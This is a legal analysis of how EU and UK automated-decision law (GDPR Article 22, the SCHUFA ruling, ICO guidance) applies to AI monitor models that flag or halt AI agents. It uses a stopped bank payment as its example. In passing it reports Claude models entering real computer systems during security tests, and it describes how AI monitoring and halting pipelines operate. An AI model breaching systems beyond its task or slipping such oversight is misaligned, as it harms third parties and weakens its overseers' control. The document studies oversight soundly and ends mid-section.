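# Legal safeguards for automated decisions, applied to AI systems that monitor other AI systems

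## How does one AI model monitor another, and which people do its decisions affect?

Companies that build or run AI systems now use AI models to monitor other AI models. The monitor model reads or scores what the monitored model does and flags behavior that looks suspicious. In some set-ups, it also stops the work.

Several bodies of law give people extra protection when a machine makes decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. European courts have ruled on automated mass screening, and administrative law in many countries sets conditions for official decisions that no civil servant has reviewed. Lawmakers and judges made these rules with decisions about people in mind, such as loan applicants or benefit claimants. A monitor model that stops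 another AI model is making a decision about software, and that decision may not mention the people it helps or harms. How far the safeguards apply to it depends a good deal on how the monitoring works.

The monitored model is usually an AI agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that act on their own in pursuit of complex goals, with only limited human oversight. People use them to write software, run parts of a business and handle personal errands. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can book the flight or pay the bill itself. The paper opens with a case from 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and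 finished the month at a loss. Little money was involved, but the same mixture of competence and unpredictable failure matters more in an agent that can move a client's money or delete a database.

### The monitoring chain

As an AI agent works, the system logs its instructions, its actions and their results, often with the reasoning text that the model writes. A monitor model reads the log and scores it. Most of the log scores low, and nobody looks at it again. A high score produces a flag, which signals that an action or session looks suspicious but changes nothing by itself. What happens next depends on the company. A second model may check the flagged cases, people may read some of them, and the company, or its software acting alone, may stop an action, a session or an account.

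People read very little of the material that AI monitors flag. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes how the company monitors its own employees' use of Claude Code, a coding agent. The monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, and software summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. By August the number of transcripts had risen to about 50 a week, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which covered Anthropic's next risk report.

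Anthropic also ran a much larger search in 2026, after it found that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for review. Claude reviewed these because there were too many for human staff to read. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about.

Speed is the other reason for using machines. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out OpenAI's timetable for monitoring its own training runs and tests. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious flags, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the flag is mistaken. OpenAI estimates that the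 monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Customers' agents are now monitored in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, the company monitors all work in which outside users let Astra operate tools. The coverage may have a gap, because the monitoring described in *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, excludes requests made through the Chat Completions interface.

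### A stopped payment

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is about to pay a small supplier's invoice when a monitor model flags the payment as possible fraud, and the system stops the agent. The supplier may have just changed its account number, which honest businesses sometimes do but fraudsters also fake. The invoice may well be genuine. The supplier does not know about the agent or the monitor, only that it has not been paid.

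### The decision levels

The bank and its software could have taken a milder step than stopping the agent, or a much stronger one. The possible steps can be ranked roughly by how much each one changes and how hard it is to undo.

| Decision level | What happens | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The system stores what the agent did | The log holds the invoice, the supplier's details and the agent's steps |
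| Flag | The monitor marks an action or session as suspicious | The payment carries a warning, but the money can still go out |
| Open the record to a human reader | A person reads the log | A fraud analyst sees the invoice and what the bank's clerk told the agent to do |
| Block one action | The system refuses a single step and the agent carries on | This supplier waits while the agent pays the others |
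| Pause | The agent's session stops until someone restarts it | Every supplier in the batch waits |
| Revoke access | A user, account or agent loses the use of a system | The agent can no longer make payments |
| Withdraw permanently | The operator retires an agent or model for good | The bank scraps the agent |

A halt is any temporary or permanent stop to an agent's action or session. A flag is much less severe. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent departed from its instructions. For some kinds of request, the developer can receive an alert while the conversation continues.

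Automated checks now routinely block single actions by AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that reviews the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person to approve each step. At Gusto, which uses the feature, about a tenth of sessions contained at least one block. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, a separate agent similarly decides whether an action that would cross a security boundary should run.

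Some users can resume a paused conversation, but others cannot. According to OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a ChatGPT user whose agent stops can often open an explanation, compare it with what they wanted, and let the work continue. On a phone, or where a customer has an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no data, the same system may end the chat with no detailed explanation and no way to resume it. Developers who connect their own software to the model also have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, though they can start a new one.

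Operators can also pause an entire model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that tests run before its use had not caught.

The order of the levels is only approximate. One signal can also trigger several levels at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for test environments that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. If the bank's system worked that way, the payment might already have left. Even "permanently" is partly a statement of intent, since a company that keeps a retired model's files could bring it back.

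### Wrong flags and missed harm

A false positive is a flag on harmless conduct, such as the agent paying a supplier's genuine invoice. A false negative is harmful conduct that the monitor did not flag, such as the agent paying a forged invoice. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a monitor flags a hundred payments and five are frauds, its precision is 5 per cent, and ninety-five honest payees have had their payments flagged. Precision does not measure how many frauds the monitor missed.

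OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that false positives from the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to computer security.

Such errors are harder to count than to define because someone has to decide which flags were wrong, and a precision figure based on those decisions will reflect any mistakes in them. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. These flags identified faulty training environments (the artificial tasks on which a model practises), which stayed in use longer as a result.

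Appeals are no better as a measure of wrong decisions. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Banning users for breaking its rules is different from halting an agent, but the figures show access being revoked on a large scale. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but there were only about 3.5 per cent as many appeals as bans, so this rate doesn't show how many bans were wrong. Some of the users who never appealed surely knew they had broken the rules, while others may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble.

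### The people behind a halted agent

An affected person is a human being who gains or loses by a decision, whether or not the decision is formally about them. The most obvious is the user or firm the agent works for. For example, when a monitor flags a payment by a bank's agent, the bank keeps its money if the flag was right, but loses time and perhaps a discount for prompt payment if it was wrong. The bank also has some influence, because it chose the agent and can complain to the company that supplies the monitor.

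Monitoring affects staff whose sessions are open to the monitor in a different way, because a log of an agent's actions also records what an employee asked for and when. Anthropic's monitoring in February 2026 covered more than 90 per cent of its employees, though it checked only a portion of their agents' actions. A fairly small minority had opted out. Anthropic gives the example of employees who use Claude Code on user data that needs privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide. So the logs can also hold information about people outside the company, who have even less idea than the employees that anyone might read it.

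The supplier is one of the third parties who depend on the agent's work. It has no contract with the monitor's maker and no interface for reviewing the findings. OpenAI advises developers to show the error to the user or operator responsible for the task, and the supplier is neither. Over-cautious monitoring can harm third parties, but monitoring can also protect them. If a fraudster had put a false account number into the supplier's invoice, the halt would have saved the supplier's money as well as the bank's. False negatives affect third parties too. After the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems, Anthropic had to notify the parties affected.

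The fourth is the monitored model, the only one the decision is formally about. It has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights, own property or bring a claim. Legal scholars have long argued over whether an AI system could be a legal person, a debate that *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) traces to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum. Whether a model might have interests that deserve weight regardless of its legal status is a separate question.

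### Why consult the law

Kolt analyzes AI agents using agency law (the rules for people who act on behalf of others) and the economics of delegation. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Using a second model as the monitor helps with speed and scale but does little about opacity, because the monitor's score may be as hard to explain as the conduct it evaluates.

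Tax offices, benefit agencies and lenders made similar decisions long before AI agents existed, sorting people in bulk by methods those people could not see. Legislatures and courts had to decide who must be told the reasons, who can demand a review, and whether that review must come before the decision takes effect or can come after. Someone has to settle the same questions for the bank's supplier.

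Lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as covering most agents as AI systems, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. Much of the protection therefore has to come from older, more general law, which applies unevenly to those affected by the stopped payment. The GDPR protects living people, so it may matter whether the supplier is a company or one woman trading under her own name. The clerk whose instructions are in the log is a living person in either case. These safeguards offer at most an analogy for the decision to halt the agent, if that is treated purely as a decision about the agent.

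## What does Article 22 of the GDPR prohibit, and what safeguards does it require?

Suppose the supplier is a woman trading under her own name. The invoice, the account number and the monitor's warning are then her personal data, and the bank is the controller because it decides why and how to process them. Article 22 gives her a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her about as seriously. A limited company sending the same invoice would not have this right.

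### The prohibition

Paragraph 1 applies only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal effect on a person, such as the loss of a benefit or a contract, or an effect of similar weight. Recital 71 (recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) gives online recruitment in which no human takes part and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of the second kind. Whether a late payment qualifies is less clear, because the article sets no threshold in money or time. A week's wait for one invoice is a nuisance to a trader with plenty of customers, but it could leave another unable to pay her rent.

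The words "right not to be subject" left some doubt about whether a person had to object before the rule applied. The EU Court of Justice settled this in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores by treating paragraph 1 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. That helps the supplier, who doesn't know the monitor exists and so wouldn't know to object. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns the design of high-risk systems, Article 22 applies to any software, however simple, that makes such a decision.

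### The exceptions

Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller. The bank and the supplier have a contract, and the bank can't sensibly pay invoices without checking for fraud. But the EU's data protection authorities, in joint guidelines of 2018, read "necessary" narrowly, so an automated decision does not qualify if the controller could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method. They accepted that a high volume of cases can help show necessity, for instance when tens of thousands of people apply for one job. Volume is a good argument for automating the scoring, which covers every invoice. It is a weaker argument for automating the halt, since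 a clerk could probably look at the few invoices that the monitor flags.

The exception for decisions authorised by law looks closer to what a monitor model does. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion, and keeping a service secure and reliable, as purposes for which EU or national law may allow solely automated decisions. The recital does not itself authorise these decisions, so the bank would need to identify a law that applies to it, permits the decision and contains suitable measures to protect the people concerned.

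Explicit consent is the least promising of the three exceptions for the bank. The supplier would have to give consent freely, in an express statement, and be able to withdraw it later. A line in the bank's standard purchasing terms would probably not qualify, because a small trader who has to accept the terms to get the work has little freedom to refuse.

### The safeguards

Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to protect the person's rights and interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention from the controller, express her point of view and contest the decision. In the bank's case, an employee would have to look at the stopped payment, hear her explain that she changed banks last month, and consider releasing the money.

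Paragraph 3 sets no deadline for human review, so a review that arrives after the rent is due might still comply. It does not require anyone to review the decision before the software stops a payment, and it does not specify the reviewer's training or powers. Its list of safeguards also does not apply to decisions that a law authorises. The authorising law must provide the "suitable measures" for those decisions, so one country may give people a quick appeal to an official while another gives them weaker protection.

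Paragraph 4 is stricter about special categories of data, such as data revealing health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or trade-union membership. A solely automated significant decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, even when the decision is necessary for a contract. Suitable protective measures must also be in place.

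This could apply to a monitor more often than its operator expects. If the bank's agent also pays a therapist's invoices or passes on union dues, its log contains sensitive data, and a monitor that reads the whole log may use them in its score even if no one planned this. The Court of Justice also treats data as sensitive when they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly.

### Where the rule came from

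The idea behind Article 22 comes from France's data protection law of January 1978. That law followed an outcry in 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. Article 2 of the law barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 let people learn and challenge the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

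The European Community adopted the rule in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. When proposing it in 1990, the European Commission explained that people have an interest in influencing decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence if an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 the Commission added that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a result from sophisticated software, because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and so abdicate responsibility. A rule about *solely* automated decisions is an odd remedy for that problem, because it may not cover an official who signs whatever the software proposes.

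The Directive covered only processing meant to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR dropped that limit from the article itself. It also made consent an exception and added human intervention and the right to contest the decision to the list of safeguards. Under Recital 71, controllers should also use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. These measures concern the quality of the decision more than the person's part in it.

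### The duty to explain

The supplier can't usefully contest a decision if she doesn't know what it was based on. Articles 13 to 15 therefore require the controller to tell people about solely automated decision-making. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks. In all three cases, the controller must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her.

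Lawyers disagreed for years about how much Article 15(1)(h) requires when it grants people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but Article 22 does not. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore entitled people to a general description of the system and not to the reasons for their own result. The Court of Justice rejected that view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

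*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) traces the dispute to a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an unfavourable automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal made little sense to her because her credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in the Federal Administrative Court. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna city administration decided that the agency had already told her enough. She challenged this decision, and Vienna's administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

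According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. CK should be able to tell which of her data the agency used and how.

Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, and neither does describing every processing step, because the Court found neither concise nor easy to follow. It suggested that a controller could instead show how much the outcome would have changed if the personal data had been different. The bank could tell the supplier that the payment was stopped because the bank had never sent money to her new account number, and that the same invoice with her old number would have gone through.

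The bank can meet this demand even if nobody can interpret the monitor model's inner workings, by running the invoice again with the old account number and checking whether the score drops. Giving the supplier the model's billions of parameters would disclose far more without explaining the score. However, a rerun shows only what the score responds to, and the company would have to test enough variations to be confident that it had found the factor that mattered. A plausible explanation that the model writes afterwards would not obviously satisfy a duty to describe what the controller actually applied.

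MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the Court's procedure for cases where a controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The controller must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, not to the person. That body balances the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would expose other people's personal data.

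The company therefore can't decide alone that its secrets outweigh her rights, and a legislature can't decide this in advance for every case. The judgment also dealt with section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, as the blog datenschutz notizen notes. That provision generally denied access where it would endanger a business or trade secret, and the Court held it incompatible with the GDPR. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling.

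Explaining a fraud check is more likely to help people evade it than explaining a credit score. If the bank discloses that a new account number triggers a halt, fraudsters can avoid using one. The bank's detection method may qualify as a trade secret, and Article 23 lets legislatures restrict the right of access for purposes such as preventing crime. But neither trade secrecy nor Article 23 gives the bank a general right to withhold all explanation.

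### The United Kingdom's new model

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has since replaced Article 22. In 2021 the government consulted on removing the article, as a taskforce of three MPs had recommended. Most respondents objected, and the government dropped the idea in 2022. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead introduced Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

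Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and defines a significant decision in much the same terms as the EU text. The general prohibition no longer applies, so a controller can automate most significant decisions without showing a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent. It can rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

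Article 22B still prohibits decisions based wholly or partly on special categories of data, with exceptions similar to the EU's. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention of crime, for which a controller need not weigh its interest against the individual's. Article 22B bars controllers from relying on that list for a solely automated significant decision. A British bank that automatically stops a sole trader's payment on suspicion of fraud would therefore normally have to weigh its interest against the trader's. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

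The government and other supporters of the change argued that the old article discouraged useful automation because it was unclear and its grounds were too narrow. Civil-society critics such as the Open Rights Group replied that the change shifts the burden to individuals, who must now notice a bad decision and fight it. The critics are right that a substantial protection has been lost. Under the EU rule, the supplier can argue that the bank had no right to leave the decision to software at all, but she usually can't make that argument under the UK rule.

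After the payment has stopped, her position is not clearly worse in Britain. Unlike paragraph 3 of the EU article, the UK safeguards cover decisions that a law authorises, and they expressly include information about the decision itself. The European Commission evidently did not regard the new model as disqualifying, because in December 2025, six months after the Act passed, it renewed its finding that UK law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

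### The European Union's unfinished reform

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would restate Article 22's prohibition as a permission, so that a controller *may* take a solely automated significant decision, but only on one of the three existing grounds.

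*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from the European digital-rights network EDRi, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Logically, the two forms allow the same decisions, and the list of grounds stays closed, unlike in the UK. The wording could still matter in court. Judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and to expect whoever relies on one to prove that it applies, and they might be less inclined to do either with a conditional permission.

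EDRi has a stronger objection to the Commission's proposal to let a decision count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. The proposal's defenders can fairly answer that this only clarifies the law, because Article 22 already requires the *decision* to be necessary, not its automation. But the change would reverse the authorities' narrow reading, so the bank could no longer lose the argument merely because a clerk was available to check the flagged invoices. The accompanying recital would have controllers choose the less intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, and would leave human review out of the comparison. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in hiring, credit and access to services, with human intervention a formality.

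Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the recast. When the first compromise draft appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, confirms that the presidency kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions because several governments had asked for it. The note also places the clarification of "necessary" in a recital. The presidency therefore dropped the recast but kept the clarification, which is likely to affect more decisions. The clarification has less legal force in a recital, because a recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it.

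A draft negotiating mandate followed on 22 June. Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions and provides that the availability of a human does not rule out automation. The draft keeps human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision, and it keeps the stricter rule for special categories of data.

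Governments did not adopt it then. *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026), from a Czech trade association that welcomed the delay, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time and the item came off the agenda. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors tried again on 7 October without success, then agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October. The GDPR part had changed in the meantime. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the presidency had dropped a proposed article on using personal data to develop AI in April, but the October text includes one. The June wording of Article 22 is therefore only a guide to the Council's agreed position, which may differ.

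The Council's work has drawn complaints from both sides, mostly about the package as a whole. The Swedish business federation, in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, accuses the Council of retreating from simplification. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, finds that the package makes data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. Ireland's minister Helen McEntee defended the October agreement as a simpler rulebook that maintains high privacy standards (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

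None of this is law yet, and the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before talks with the Council can begin, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen gives February 2027 as the expected date. That would miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set for the whole package. Lithuania would then lead the negotiations for the Council, because it takes over the presidency from Ireland in January 2027.

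## When does a machine's score or flag count as the decision?

In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it only produced credit scores and others made the decisions. A bank accused of breaching Article 22 can make much the same argument, that its monitor only marked a payment as suspicious and a clerk then decided to hold it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

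SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative report on her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

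In 2020, Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ challenged the refusal before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Noguera (2024), in an introductory note to the judgment, points out that a bank employee had made the final decision on the loan. Companies had generally understood that Article 22 did not apply to them if a human made the final decision.

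The Court held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's software had produced that result by profiling, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

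The Court treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score, in which no human took part, as the decision. It did not ask whether the bank employee's later involvement was meaningful, and considered the employee's actions only as evidence of how much the bank relied on the score.

The Court chose this reading because a lender and a credit agency could otherwise have avoided the safeguards by dividing the work between them. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

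A company that sells fraud scores to banks is in a similar position to SCHUFA if the banks hold nearly every payment it scores as risky. But the Wiesbaden court asked about a score that one controller passes to another. A company that scores payments purely on the bank's instructions would usually be a processor, which handles data on the bank's behalf, and the bank would owe the supplier the explanation. The gap is smaller then, because the GDPR requires the bank's contract with a processor to make the processor help the bank answer such requests.

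SCHUFA also scored a person, whereas a monitor model scores an agent's actions. If the monitor flags a payment because the supplier has changed her account number, it is in effect assessing her. If it flags the payment because the agent skipped an approval step, it is not assessing her, but her payment still stops. Recital 71 refers to evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, while Article 22 contains no such limit. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle which of them governs a case like this.

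### How much reliance is enough?

The Court did not say what percentage of scores a company must follow before a score counts as the decision. It took the phrase "draws strongly" from the question it was asked, accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts, and concluded that the score played "a determining role". The judgment would be of little help to a national court deciding a case about a bank that follows 70 per cent of its monitor's flags.

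Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 payments and flags 100, and a clerk holds 97 of those flagged. The finding in SCHUFA concerned what happened after a bad score, so the comparable figure is 97 out of 100. Nobody looked at the other 9,900 payments, so they are not evidence of whether the clerk acts independently.

A clerk who agrees with the monitor even 97 per cent of the time may be approving whatever it proposes, or may be checking each case and finding that the monitor is right. The wording in SCHUFA could cover both, because it concerns what followed the score. On that reading, however, buying a more accurate monitor would make its score count as the decision, even if a careful clerk kept checking cases exactly as before. It seems more sensible to ask whether the clerk could and would have reached a different result if the evidence had supported one. The wider reading still has some merit,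 since the supplier needs an explanation of the score however careful the clerk was.

The supplier would also find it hard to prove that the bank relied on the machine's flags, because she knows only about her own payment and cannot see what the bank did with the other 99. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for showing that they comply with its basic principles, as the Court recalled in SCHUFA, and a regulator can demand records that a supplier can't. Monitoring systems should produce better records than most lenders have. If the log shows when each flag was raised and confirmed, an investigator can easily spot a clerk who confirmed a hundred flags in ten minutes.

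Regulators and courts have since acted on other uses of scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian decision against automated credit-scoring indicators and a November 2025 German ruling that ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites. These cases have not yet produced a general measure of reliance on a score.

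Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, draws a wider test from SCHUFA and a series of national decisions. An intermediate output can count as an automated decision if it materially shapes what happens next, and several automated steps can count together if their combined effect is serious. A one-day hold on a single invoice may be trivial, but a hold on every invoice for six months might ruin a small trader. Mike also distinguishes between losing one transaction and losing standing within a system. Passing over a driver for one trip has too small an effect for Article 22, but a flag that lowers the driver's standing, and with it the chance of future work, can be serious enough. The wider test is Mike's own synthesis, and the Court of Justice has not adopted it.

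The distinction matters for a monitor that "only flags". The flag has no effect on the supplier if her payment goes out on time and the warning isn't kept. But if the warning stays on her file and makes the monitor more likely to flag her next invoice, the case is much closer to the ones Mike has in mind.

A Dutch court faced a similar question before SCHUFA, in a case about SyRI, a government system that looked for likely welfare fraud. SyRI produced risk reports on people, which officials could then investigate. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that submitting a risk report significantly affected the person, although it had no legal effect. The court treated this effect, and the report's inclusion in a register, as relevant to the right to private life, but did not rule on whether the report met the GDPR's definition of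 an automated decision.

### What counts as human involvement?

If a court treats the clerk's action, rather than the monitor's score, as the decision, the bank still has to show that the clerk's involvement was meaningful. Under the basic test in the European regulators' guidelines (adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018), the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A reviewer who rubber-stamps every score therefore does not take the decision out of Article 22, as Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

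The regulators' first draft told reviewers to consider all the available input and output data. Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) objected that this is not always feasible with machine learning, and that it would not prove meaningful involvement anyway. The system has to be interpretable enough for a person to assess. A reviewer could read every line of an agent's log and still not know why the monitor gave it a high score.

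The most detailed version of the test comes from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the country's data protection regulator, in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) sets out criteria that a reviewer should meet for every decision about a person:

- **Competence.** The reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
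- **Authority.** The reviewer has the discretion to alter the decision and can influence the outcome.
- **Information.** The reviewer takes into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.
- **Timing.** The review happens before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it.

Spot-checks are not enough, because no human was involved in the cases that nobody checked. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

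The people who designed or built the system do not count as reviewers. They finished their work before the system assessed this supplier's invoice, so they could not have changed her result. An engineer who sets the score at which payments stop greatly influences suppliers as a group, but has never considered whether this one is honest. A clerk who only enters the data does not count either.

The ICO makes an exception for software that simply applies a rule a person has set, such as refusing a certain type of payment card. It treats the person as having made the decision. A filter that holds every payment to a new account number might qualify. A model that weighs the new number against the invoice's size and wording would not, because it evaluates the individual case. This distinction makes sense as a test of who exercised judgment, but an honest supplier who has just changed banks is no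 better off under the fixed rule.

Two of the ICO's examples show how small the difference can be between a flag that a person acts on and a solely automated decision. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful human involvement. In the second, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer complains. That decision is solely automated because any human review happens after it is made, though the complaint procedure may still be a valuable safeguard.

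Authority also depends on what happens to reviewers who disagree with the machine. In a 2019 post on its website, the ICO said they should be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that the ICO also wanted organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible way to treat the clerk who confirms 97 flags out of 100, since the high rate justifies an investigation but does not prove that the review was inadequate. The Dutch data protection authority went a little further in a 2025 consultation draft, which PPC Land reports as saying that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case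 calls for it.

The same authority's case against Uber is the closest parallel to a monitor that halts a payment. From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and it permanently deactivated some after persistently low customer ratings. In August 2026 the authority fined the company €824,990,000. The drivers had complained to the French regulator, CNIL, whose *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that even the temporary deactivations were automated decisions with a significant effect, because nobody intervened and the drivers could not earn while they lasted. Uber has appealed. Its spokesperson told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews. Reviews after a deactivation would not answer the authority's objection, because its deputy chair, Monique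 Verdier, said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

The UK guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in August Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) described the text as not yet final. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

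A statutory code of practice will follow. It will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator asked companies for evidence on AI agents to help it write the code. The topics included logging and who counts as the controller, so the code may clarify the position of a bank that buys its agent from one company and its monitor from another.

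### "Decision support" in recruitment

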